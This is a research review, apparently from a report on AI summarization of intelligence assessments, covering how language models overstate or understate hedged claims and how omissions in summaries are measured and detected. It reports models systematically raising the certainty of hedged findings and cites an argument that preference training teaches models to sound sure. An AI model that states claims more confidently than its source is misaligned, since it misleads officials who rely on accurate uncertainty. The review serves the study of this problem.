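Most of the evidence on how often models change the certainty of a text comes from Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They start from an imagined function *c* that gives the certainty of any text on a scale from 0 to 1. The certainty difference for one rewrite is

δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source)

δ is positive when a rewrite sounds more certain than its source and negative when it sounds less certain. The certainty distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero. If a model rewrites ten sentences and makes four sound more certain and two less certain, the rate is 60%, and the model has raised certainty twice as often as it lowered it.

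Nobody can observe *c* directly. Earlier tools scored each text by itself, but their scores bunched near the top. One tool gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the source with the rewrite. The texts were labelled only Text A and Text B. The model reasoned about the wording, then chose one of five answers, from "clearly A" through "no clear difference" to "clearly B". It then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. If the two answers agreed on direction but not on strength, the researchers used the weaker one. If the answers disagreed on direction, they counted the pair as unchanged.

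To check this judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people each compare 20 pairs of texts from a set of 240 pairs. The annotators agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical annotator's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is thus a better guide to the typical reader than one person picked at random, but that is a low standard. Two officials could easily disagree about whether a rewrite had changed the certainty of a judgement.

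The judge also reports some changes in certainty that may not be there. In an earlier trial, it correctly identified 99 of 100 rewrites meant to be less certain and 91 of 100 meant to be more certain. But among 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it reported a change in 13, nine of them toward greater certainty. A few of these changes may have been real, since people also disagreed about such pairs, but a distortion rate near 10% could still be mostly noise.

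### Results for single sentences

Belem and colleagues tested five models on 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased every finding and sentence. They also rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist would and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed. The last two columns give the number of increases for every decrease.

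| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: simplified | Increases per decrease: science | Increases per decrease: radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
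| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The rates range from 12.5% to 75.3%. Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it in both science and radiology. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science but raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it on radiology. Llama was balanced on science but lowered certainty more often than it raised it on radiology.

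Most of the changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge rated "clearly" different, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4.3 and 15.6%, although four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. A change from "likely" to "will" would probably count as a clear difference. So the 75% figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the news rewrites would mislead a reader. Replacing the judge with an older classifier also gave lower rates, but science remained worse than radiology.

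The models were more likely to overstate the certainty of hedged sentences. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the least certain scientific findings and lowered it in 20 to 50% of the most certain ones. In radiology, the models raised the certainty of 25 to 30% of the uncertain sentences. These figures are more relevant to a key judgement than the overall rates, because the directive requires analysts to express uncertainty about their major judgements.

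Part of the gap between the two fields may come from the instructions. The prompt for paraphrasing science included a rule against copying phrases from the source, so a model that followed it closely would have to replace "may" with something else. The radiology prompt had no such rule, but neither did the news prompt, so the instructions can't explain the high rates for news.

Journalists also change the certainty of findings. Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to published news sentences about the same findings and got a rate of 23.9%, compared with 44.3 to 75.3% for models. They warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the journalists may have had other information and different editorial aims. A fair test would give people and models the same findings and instructions.

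Larger models did not solve the problem. Belem and colleagues ran the worst task in each field on bigger versions of three of the models. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which each model raised or lowered certainty:

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | Radiology paraphrase: raised | Radiology paraphrase: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
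| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

The share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell from 74.8% for the smallest Claude model to 55.7% for the largest, but the share for radiology hardly changed. On news, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty in 31.0% of rewrites and raised it in 15.1%, the opposite bias from most models. On radiology, nearly all its errors raised certainty. An agency therefore can't assume that a model's errors will go in the same direction on different kinds of text.

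GPT-5.4 mini changed certainty least often in both tasks, and it was also the judge. The older classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order, so favoritism is a less likely explanation. Belem and colleagues ran their experiments between March and May 2026, so newer models may do better.

Lowering the temperature to zero increased distortion by 9 to 20% across the five models, and most of the additional changes were toward greater certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee had found that the same setting greatly reduced overgeneralization. An agency that chose it for that reason might therefore get summaries that state claims with too much certainty.

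### Repeated paraphrase

When software splits a report into parts and merges their summaries, the model rewrites its own earlier output. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase a sentence five times in a row and compared every version with the original.

In science, nearly all the change came with the first paraphrase, but in radiology it kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, the share with raised certainty grew by a further 13 to 20 percentage points between the first version and the fifth, while the share with lowered certainty stayed nearly flat. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Each change was small, but the last version states as fact what the radiologist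 had only suggested.

If each of Claude's five paraphrases had independently raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences, and no later paraphrase had lowered it again, 67% of the sentences would have ended up more certain (1 − 0.8⁵). The actual figure was 40%, which suggests that some sentences are much more likely than others to change in this way, just as some instructions were more likely than others to be lost in compaction.

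Belem and colleagues suggest that results for the radiology texts kept getting worse because their sentences have more hedges to lose. They counted 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words in the radiology texts and 1.54 in the science texts. The fields differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation. For the specimen, which needs two stages of summarizing, the cumulative effect would probably be modest. It could be larger for an assistant that repeatedly compacts its context.

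### Results for whole documents

In a test closer to summarizing a report than rewriting a single sentence is, Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase 500 academic abstracts in full and also condense each to one sentence. The models also paraphrased and simplified the findings sections of 800 radiology reports. A judge matched the claims in each output to those in the source, then compared the certainty of each matched pair.

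Certainty changed much less often here, in 15.0 to 24.8% of the matched claims from abstracts and 2.0 to 5.0% of the matched sentences from radiology reports. For abstracts, however, the errors were much more one-sided, with 3.1 to 11.3 increases in certainty for every decrease. Even GPT-5.4 nano and Llama, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often on single scientific sentences, raised it more than three times as often as they lowered it on abstracts. For radiology reports, there were 0.9 to 4.6 increases for every decrease.

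These results need more caution than those for single sentences, because Belem and colleagues haven't checked the document judge against independent human ratings. They tested the medical version on 160 specially written pairs, but they also used these pairs to improve its instructions. They didn't test the academic version this way. The published rates also combine one-sentence summaries with full paraphrases, although an official would mostly care about the summaries.

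The low radiology figure may understate how often models change hedged sentences. Most sentences in these reports state plain observations, such as clear lungs, without a hedge. If one sentence in six is hedged and the models change only those, a rate of 4% for all sentences would mean that they changed 24% of the hedged ones. The real share may be smaller, since some reports have several hedged sentences, but it could be many times the published rate. Intelligence reports also mix hedged judgements with plain facts about ranges and roads, so an agency should measure errors in the two separately.

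Both document rates cover only claims that remain in the output. If a model omits the dissent on page 52, the judge has nothing to match, and the certainty distortion rate doesn't change.

### Possible causes

Shortening is part of the explanation, because a sentence can do without its hedges. In a statistical analysis by Belem and colleagues, shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, but the effect of news style remained after they controlled for length. Even when a news rewrite was within one word of the source's length, several models raised certainty about half the time, so they were also choosing stronger words.

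Some of these word choices seem to come from the habits of a genre. When asked to write news, Claude and Gemini often opened with phrases such as "Researchers have discovered", and their distortion rates were 27 and 15 points higher than for plain paraphrase. GPT-5.4 nano tended to keep the scientists' "We find", and its rate rose by only 7 points. A model may have learned from science journalism to present findings as settled, and from radiology to express doubt in standard terms. But genre can't be the whole cause, because plain paraphrases of science also had high distortion rates, and the models changed certainty more often than the human-written news did.

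Another possible cause is the training that makes a model helpful. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers and then train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters reward confident, complete answers and penalize admissions of doubt, so the model learns to sound sure. The paper includes no experiment of its own. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work with more direct evidence, in which a preference for stronger wording appeared after this kind of training, but that work tested answers to questions, not rewrites of a text. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Llama and GPT-5.4 nano showed little or no upward bias on single scientific sentences, even though they were also trained to follow instructions. A better test would compare the same model's rewrites before and after preference training.

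Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they already accept and weaken those they doubt. They asked models about each scientific claim and compared the answers with the changes in the models' rewrites. They found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1), so prior belief alone doesn't explain the pattern. Familiarity might still matter. A model's training data may include many confident statements of a general scientific claim but none about a particular patient's lungs, which would fit the lower rates in radiology. Nobody has tested this separately.

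Models may also use the same hedge for different levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied the hedges that 13 models used in their own answers. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted it, and calculated the average confidence for each hedge. When they used these averages to predict confidence on new questions from the same dataset, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different dataset, it was 0.12 to 0.29.

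If a model uses "likely" to mean different things in different settings, it might swap the word for another hedge too freely. This would explain errors that make judgements either stronger or weaker better than it would explain a bias towards certainty. Liu and Cohan didn't study rewriting, though, and a model could have trouble expressing its own confidence but still copy someone else's hedge correctly.

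### Asking the model to preserve certainty

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to keep the original level of certainty. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science prompts, one at a time: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text".

With all three instructions, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two instructions reduced errors in both directions but did not remove the bias towards certainty. The third brought the ratio of increases to decreases in certainty close to 1 for paraphrases.

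Of 100 paraphrases with all three instructions, about 19 were more certain than the source and 21 were less certain. These errors nearly cancel in an average, but a reader who sees one of the 40 altered sentences still gets the wrong level of certainty. If one official reads that the missiles "will" move and another reads that they "may", both are misled about how certain the source was.

A likely reason is that the instruction makes a model more cautious in general without making it compare each new sentence with the original. A cautious model will keep more hedges, but it may also add "may" to a plain statement or replace "likely" with something weaker. Belem and colleagues propose showing the model examples of good rewrites, training models specifically to preserve certainty, or having a second model compare each rewrite with its source and reject those that change the certainty. They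 tested none of these proposals.

Some of the remaining 40% is probably noise from the judge, and the rule against copying phrases may have made paraphrasing harder than necessary. For an intelligence summary, a better instruction might be to copy every likelihood term and confidence level exactly as the analysts wrote it. The model could follow this instruction without estimating how certain a sentence sounds. It is also untested, but an agency could easily try it.

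### Would intelligence reports behave like radiology or science news?

None of these experiments used intelligence reports, so any answer for those reports is an inference. The likelihood terms in a key judgement are more like those in radiology reports. They come from a short, conventional list, and the judgement usually concerns one event that was not in the model's training data. A model summarizing such a judgement should therefore be less likely to replace it with a familiar, more confident version.

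Experiments with fixed lists offer some support. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of numerical predictions and had them choose one of seven phrases for likelihood and one of seven for certainty. A score of 1 meant a model used its whole list and always chose stronger phrases for higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and the next best model 0.78.

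GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 on certainty and no model exceeded 0.40, though GPT-5.4 reached 0.57 with a different measure of uncertainty. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the numbers. If summaries have the same tendency, "low confidence" could become "moderate confidence" while "likely" stays correct. But copying a word is easier than choosing one from numbers, so the danger may be smaller than this result suggests.

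Other parts of an intelligence report look more like science writing. Explanations of a government's motives are general claims, often about matters that newspapers have covered at length, and analysts hedge them with ordinary words such as "suggests". An official who asks for a "punchy" briefing is also inviting something close to news style. An agency also cannot assume that analysts used the official scale for every judgement. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments estimates in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. If this one person's impression is right, many reports use "likely" in its everyday sense.

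Summarising a report once would probably preserve the likelihood term in a key judgement more often than the science results suggest, but do less well with hedges in the supporting analysis. Summarising it repeatedly is more worrying, because radiology was the field where certainty kept rising with each paraphrase, and intelligence reports may contain hedges about as often as radiology reports do.

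An agency could easily check the first part of this prediction by having a model summarize a few hundred published key judgements and counting how many likelihood terms and confidence levels changed or disappeared. Software could do most of the counting for terms on the official list, without needing a model to judge how certain each sentence sounds.

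## How omissions are measured and found

Software can count the likelihood terms in a summary because the words to search for are known in advance. A missing passage is harder to find because someone must first decide what the summary should have contained.

### Why checking the summary is not enough

Each of the specimen summary's five sentences matches the report, so checking them would not reveal what is missing. If the software put a page number after every sentence, the official could confirm each one, but no citation would point to a page that the summary ignored. She might still find an omission by luck, because the citation for the officer's report would probably lead to page 4, where she could notice (B), the caveat about his indirect access. No citation would lead her to (C), the satellite images, or (D), the dissent.

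Developers often ask a second model, acting as judge, whether anything is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such judges on clinical notes. They built 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. In 298 copies they removed the main statement of a fact, and in the other 202 they added or altered something. A judge passed if it scored the flawed copy below the sound one. Guessing would pass about half the time. Eight judge designs passed on 79 to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but on only 50 to 63% of the omissions. When the judges had only one note to assess, as they would in a hospital, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes.

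Fox and colleagues think the open question fails because it gives the model nothing to check. They cite AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models received both an original text and an edited version. The models were good at spotting insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions. AbsenceBench's developers attribute the drop to the models' attention mechanism, because a gap contains no token to attend to. If that is right, rewording the question shouldn't help much. Fox and colleagues tried new wordings, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimization. These changes made the judges flag more or fewer notes overall, but didn't make them better at telling flawed notes from sound ones.

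Detection worked better when a model started from the source, listing the facts that the consultation established and then checking the note for each one. A version with separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another, but this matters less for a five-sentence summary, where a reader would see the fact in either place.

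These detection rates are still low. Suppose 300 of an agency's 1,000 summaries have a serious omission. At the single prompt's rates, the check would flag about 111 of them, along with 43 of the 700 sound summaries. Of the 846 summaries without a flag, 189 would be flawed. A clean result would therefore reduce the official's risk of reading a flawed summary only from 30% to 22%.

### Coverage as a weighted score

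To measure coverage, an evaluator divides the source into *units*, short statements that a summary either contains or lacks. Each unit gets a weight for its importance. Coverage is then a weighted recall:

coverage = Σ *wᵢcᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of unit *i*, and *cᵢ* is 1 if the summary contains the unit and 0 if it doesn't. The formula divides the total weight of the units in the summary by the total weight of all units.

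Suppose an evaluator draws 20 units from the specimen. The five-sentence summary contains 12 of them, including the likelihood, the thirty-day period and the road closures. The weights below are invented.

| Units | Number | Weight of each | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the move; low confidence | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Other statements that the summary repeats | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| (B): the officer's indirect access | 1 | 5 | No |
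| (C): no loading at the depot; no work at the launch sites | 2 | 10 | No |
| (D): one agency judges the move unlikely; it suspects an exercise | 2 | 10 | No |
| Background, such as the history of the missile force | 3 | 1 | No |

All 12 statements are accurate, so faithfulness is 100%. If every unit counts equally, coverage is 12 out of 20, or 60%. With the weights in the table, the covered units total 30 out of 78, so coverage is 38%.

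The figure depends partly on how the evaluator divides the text. If she treated the images as one unit of weight 10 instead of two, and did the same for the dissent, coverage for the same summary would rise to 30 out of 58, or 52%. She should therefore fix the units and weights before seeing any summaries. Otherwise she could easily adjust them, even unintentionally, until a favored model did well.

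A single score can also reward a bad summary. A summary that contained only (C) and (D) would score 40 out of 78, or 51%. This is higher than the score for the original five sentences, but the official would learn why some people doubted a judgement without learning what the judgement was. Coverage is useful for comparing models across many reports, but a list of the missing units is more useful for a single report.

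### Where the weights come from

The *Pyramid method*, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, weights each unit by the number of people who include it when summarizing the same text. Annotators mark the units that appear in each person's summary. A few units appear in nearly every summary and many appear in only one, which gives the pyramid its shape.

Suppose five analysts summarize the specimen. All five include the likelihood, four the low confidence, three the dissent, two the images and one the missiles' range. A machine's summary that includes the likelihood, the confidence level and the range gets 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 points. The best three units would get 5 + 4 + 3 = 12, so the pyramid score is 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. Brevity doesn't lower this score, because the method compares a summary with the best one of the same size. The coverage formula, with the same weights, would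 divide by the total for all five units and give 10 ÷ 15, or 67%.

The method was an advance because it allowed for differences between good summaries of the same text. But it needs several human summaries of every text, and Nenkova and Passonneau recommended about five for stable scores. That is practical for a test set but not for daily use. Its weights also measure how many people mentioned a point, which can differ from how important it is. In the example, the images count for less than half as much as the likelihood, and if all five analysts had overlooked them, omitting them would not have lowered the machine summary's score.

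Human summaries used as answer keys can also contain errors and omissions. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies. An evaluator who relied on those notes would miss any omission that both the model and the clinician had made.

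An evaluator can also weight each fact by its effect on a decision. *MED-OMIT*, by Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, measures how important each fact from a medical conversation is to a simulated differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. For the specimen, an evaluator could ask readers for the probability of a move with and without each passage. If (C) lowered the average answer from 65% to 45%, its weight would be 20. This is close to the careful-reader test for an omission. However, the weights would depend on what the readers already knew. The dissent might change the estimate a lot for readers who believed all the evidence pointed to a move, but very little for readers who had already seen the images.

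Whoever sets the weights needs a written rubric. In Fox and colleagues' study, two leading models graded the severity of the same details without a rubric and agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66. The second figure comes from a different pair of models and a larger set of details, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement.

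### Checking whether a fact is covered

An omission detector has to identify which parts of the source matter and check whether the summary covers them. EmbedKDECheck, which Oukelmoun and colleagues published in 2025, only checks coverage. It converts the source and the summary into embeddings, then uses *kernel density estimation*, which measures how closely points cluster, to find parts of the source whose embeddings have few summary embeddings nearby.

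This takes little computation and needs no human summary, but it relies on a missing fact being far from everything the summary mentions. In the specimen, (C) and the first sentence of the summary are both about the depot and the launch sites, so the detector could easily treat (C) as covered and flag the history of the missile force instead. It has no measure of importance to correct this, and it doesn't guarantee how many omissions it will catch.

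*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source and checks whether a language model then assigns the summary a lower probability. Suppose a summary says that images show no loading at the depot. If page 31 of the source is edited to say that the images show heavy loading, the model should assign that summary a lower probability. The probability of a summary that never mentions the images should change less.

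The method needs a model that reports the probability of each token. It takes a fixed summary *S* of *T* tokens and a source *X*, and calculates the average log-probability

ℓ(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*sₜ* | *X*, *s*₁ … *sₜ*₋₁)

The model doesn't write anything at this stage. It assigns a probability to each token of the existing summary, given the source and the tokens before it. The software then repeats the calculation with the edited source *X*′ and takes the difference:

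Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

If the average falls from −2.00 to −2.08, Δ is 0.08, so the typical token has become about 8% less probable. A large Δ suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a small one suggests an omission. The full version averages Δ over up to three replacements to reduce the effect of any particular edit.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in one fact. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Across four small open models, the full version scored 0.764 to 0.825. The best competing method that used only the text scored 0.640, and their own English adaptation of EmbedKDECheck scored 0.501. They did not test the original EmbedKDECheck software, so the last score doesn't settle how good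 it is.

When the edits came from unrelated examples as a control, AUROC dropped to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the score depends on changing the right fact. With one replacement per fact, the method worked best on quantities (0.888) and less well on qualifications (0.766), which are closer to caveats. There were only 20 and 24 pairs of these kinds, so the difference may not be reliable.

One weakness is that rewording a fact without changing its meaning also changes the summary's probability. Subtracting this effect lowered AUROC to between 0.591 and 0.624. Many of the "omissions" replaced a fact with a vaguer statement instead of leaving it out, such as "a large share" in place of "nearly three quarters". Twelve of the 80 pairs had construction defects, though removing them hardly changed the results. The most important limitation is that someone has to name the fact first, and an agency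 that already knew to ask about the images could search the summary for them.

### Learning what matters from past summaries

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, address the question of importance. Their detector learns salience from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use. It works in four steps:

1. For 5,000 hospital admissions, a model compares each sentence of the patient's notes with the doctor's summary. It labels the sentence 0 if the summary doesn't reflect it, 1 if the summary reflects it indirectly and 2 if the summary states it.
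2. A smaller model learns to predict which sentences get a 1 or a 2. Its prediction is the sentence's salience.
3. For a new patient, the small model ranks all the sentences and keeps the top 100. This number is the review budget.
4. A language model labels those 100 against the machine-written summary on the same scale. The detector shows the reviewer the sentences with a 0.

Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 admissions. At least one doctor confirmed 56.4% of OmitEHR's candidates as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. When a general language model judged importance instead, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. OmitEHR was also cheaper, at 3 to 13 cents per summary. The doctors did not know which system had produced a candidate, but every candidate came with a short model-written explanation, which may have influenced them.

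The test shows that many of the flags were useful, but it doesn't measure what share of omissions the detector caught. To measure that, doctors would have had to read all the notes, about 580 sentences per admission. About 37% of those sentences, more than 200 per admission, counted as salient, and the detector's budget lets it examine only 100, so many go unchecked. Lin and colleagues offer no guarantee about the unchecked sentences.

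A more serious problem for intelligence work is that a detector trained on past summaries learns to overlook what they omitted. If those summaries mentioned a source's indirect access in only 15% of the cases where the report did, the detector would learn to give such sentences a salience of about 0.15, and (B) could rank below the range of the missiles. If it were trained on documents like the 2002 white paper on Iraq, it would learn that gaps in collection and dissents by named agencies don't belong in a summary.

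The detector could also miss (B) because of how coverage is labeled. A sentence gets a 1 if it supports a claim in the summary but adds a value, timing or method that the summary lacks. That the officer heard of the order from a colleague might well count as an addition of this kind to "a source reports that the general staff has ordered fuel and crews", and the detector would then treat (B) as covered. An agency could avoid this by also flagging caveats labeled 1, but this would produce more false alarms. (C) and (D) support nothing in the summary, so they would probably get a 0 if they ranked high enough to be checked.

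### A bound on what stays hidden

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, are the only ones of the four groups to offer a statistical guarantee. Their detector gives every source sentence two scores, one for importance and one for how likely it is to be missing from the summary. It shows the reviewer each sentence that passes a threshold on both. The guarantee concerns the *omission loss* of a document:

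loss = true omissions that the detector does not show ÷ all true omissions

A document without omissions has a loss of zero. If a summary has five omissions and the detector shows four, the loss is 0.2. In the main experiments, Bedi and colleagues chose thresholds that keep the average loss at or below 0.15, with 95% confidence.

The researchers find such thresholds using *calibration* documents whose omissions are known. The software begins with very low thresholds, so the reviewer sees nearly everything, then tests stricter pairs in an order fixed in advance. It stops when the data no longer rule out an average loss above 0.15, then picks the passing pair that gives the reviewer the least to read. It has to test both thresholds together. When the researchers calibrated importance alone and then added an untested threshold for coverage, the average loss rose to between 19% and 50%.

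Ruling out an average loss above 0.15 requires at least 19 calibration documents. Even if all *n* documents had a loss of zero, 0.85ⁿ would have to be below 0.05. It is 0.054 for 18 documents and 0.046 for 19.

The table shows the results on new documents, with Llama 3.3 as the summarizer.

| Type of text | Source sentences per document | Average loss | Share of the source shown to the reviewer |
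|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 2.0% | 26.4% |
| Consultations | 52 | 5.7% | 29.3% |
| Hospital stays | 115 | 10.4% | 62.0% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| Discharge records | 359 | 9.1% | 65.7% |

The average loss was below 15% for every type, but for the three longer types the reviewer had to read 62 to 72% of the source. For the specimen, that would be 37 to 43 pages. The share could be higher because the specimen is longer than any of these texts and its summary is far shorter. It could be lower if the agency counted only caveats and contrary evidence as important.

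An average loss below 15% is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem. In the long documents, the detector missed at least one omission 56 to 94% of the time. The loss counts all omissions equally, so missing (C) would add no more to it than missing a detail about roads. The guarantee holds only if new documents resemble the calibration set, so an agency that calibrated on reports about missiles would have to recalibrate for reports about elections.

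The results also depend on what counts as a "true" omission. For calibration, GPT-5 labelled which sentences were important, using one human summary as a guide. CARE can therefore inherit the gaps in human summaries, as OmitEHR can. When two clinicians made their own lists of omissions for the consultations, the average loss was 6.7% by one list and 21.0% by the other. That check covered only 15 documents, but the second figure is above the target. An agency could calibrate on its own analysts' labels, which would remove the dependence on GPT-5 but not the disagreement between analysts.

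Bedi and colleagues also ran a small trial in which three clinicians looked for omissions in 75 reviews. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions in an average of 11.4 minutes. With CARE, the clinicians highlighted or the software flagged 79.0% of the omissions in about the same time. That figure includes omissions that the software flagged but the clinician ignored. The share that the clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, and that increase could be chance (p = 0.08). No clinician scored the edited summaries, so it is unclear whether the edits improved them.

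### Reviewing the specimen from the source

None of the four detectors is ready for a 60-page intelligence report, but the idea of starting from the source is easy to use without them. A reviewer, with or without a model's help, could do the following:

1. Before reading the summary, list everything in the report that limits or contradicts the key judgement. Include the weaknesses of sources, conditions, gaps in collection, contrary evidence and dissents, each with its page number and exact words.
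2. For each item, ask a closed question, such as "Does the summary state that the officer heard of the order from a colleague?" The possible answers are yes, partly and no.
3. Put every item with a "partly" or "no" under the summary, where the official will see it.

Reviewers complete the first step before reading the summary because someone who has just read that a move is likely may be less inclined to notice a quiet depot. Fox and colleagues estimate that the list of facts accounted for about a third of the improvement over ordinary judges, and that the closed questions, which ask for a verdict on each fact, accounted for the rest.

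Applied to the specimen, the comparison would look like this:

| Item in the report | Page | Does the summary state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the judgement is low | 1 | Yes |
| (B) The officer heard of the order from a colleague | 4 | No |
| (C) Images show no loading and no work at the launch sites | 31 | No |
| (D) One agency judges the move unlikely and suspects an exercise | 52 | No |

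The official would then receive the five sentences with a note:

> This summary leaves out that the main source heard of the order second-hand (page 4), that recent satellite images show no preparations (page 31), and that one agency judges the move unlikely (page 52).

This takes her less than ten seconds to read. It also leaves the summary unchanged, so she can see what the model omitted and judge how much to trust it next time.

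The reviewer's time is the larger burden. The illustrative estimates below assume 500 words a page and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The last row also assumes that the reviewer reads a list of 40 items of 40 words each and, for ten of them, goes back to the report for half a page of context.

| What the reviewer reads | Words | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole report | 30,000 | 120 |
| 62 to 72% of it, as CARE required for long texts | 18,600–21,600 | 74–86 |
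| A list that a model has prepared, with some context | 4,100 | 16 |

If the reviewer also needs 15 seconds to decide on each item, the list takes about 26 minutes. That saves a lot of time, but the review depends on a model having listed the right items. The model should find (D) easily because the report labels it as a dissent, but (C) is unlabelled. The request should therefore include the key judgement and ask for any observation that would be surprising if the judgement were true. An agency would also need people to read a sample of reports in full to find out how often the lists were incomplete.

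The analysts who wrote the report already know what limits its judgements, so they could make a better list than any model. Making the list would take them some time before publication, but the same list could then work for every later summary, of any length and from any model.

### Tests on policy and intelligence text

Nearly all the evidence on detecting omissions comes from medicine and meetings. The available work on policy and intelligence writing mostly tests other abilities. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a benchmark built from long policy reports at RAND, a US research institute. Language-model systems had to sort claims about the reports into six categories of truthfulness, including unsupported assertions and partial inaccuracies. The systems were right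 48 to 54% of the time.

If the six categories were equally common, guessing would give about 17%, so the systems had some ability. But a model that misjudges about half of such claims would be a poor checker of a policy summary's faithfulness, at least in the basic configurations RAND tested. The test did not directly measure omissions, because every item was a claim that somebody had already written down. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark for turning scientific papers into policy briefs, is closer to summarizing but does not use intelligence reports.

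The intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing has asked how anyone could verify that language models comply with Directive 203. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* lists this as a research question but doesn't answer it. The staff want to know whether the models' statements are objective, politically independent and traceable to their sources. They say they worry about fabricated sources and different outputs from identical inputs. A summary could satisfy them on all of these points and still omit the images, because tracing statements to sources only checks what the summary includes.

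*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) is more relevant to omissions. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, proposed criteria for testing AI tools against two of the directive's standards and recommended an experiment. Under these standards, analysts should separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternative explanations. To meet the criteria for the second standard, a tool would have to offer a plausible alternative to the main judgement and explain its strengths or weaknesses. A summary of the specimen that did this might include the yearly exercise, but it wouldn't necessarily mention the dissenting agency, because a model could present the alternative without attributing it to the agency.

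None of these works counts omissions in summaries of real intelligence reports. The closest is the SMARTBOOK study, in which an expert analyst edited machine-written reports on news events and spent most of the effort adding evidence. Agencies may have run better tests and kept them classified. A public test could use declassified estimates, but a famous one, such as the 2002 estimate on Iraq, would be a poor choice because models' training data probably includes many discussions of its missing caveats.

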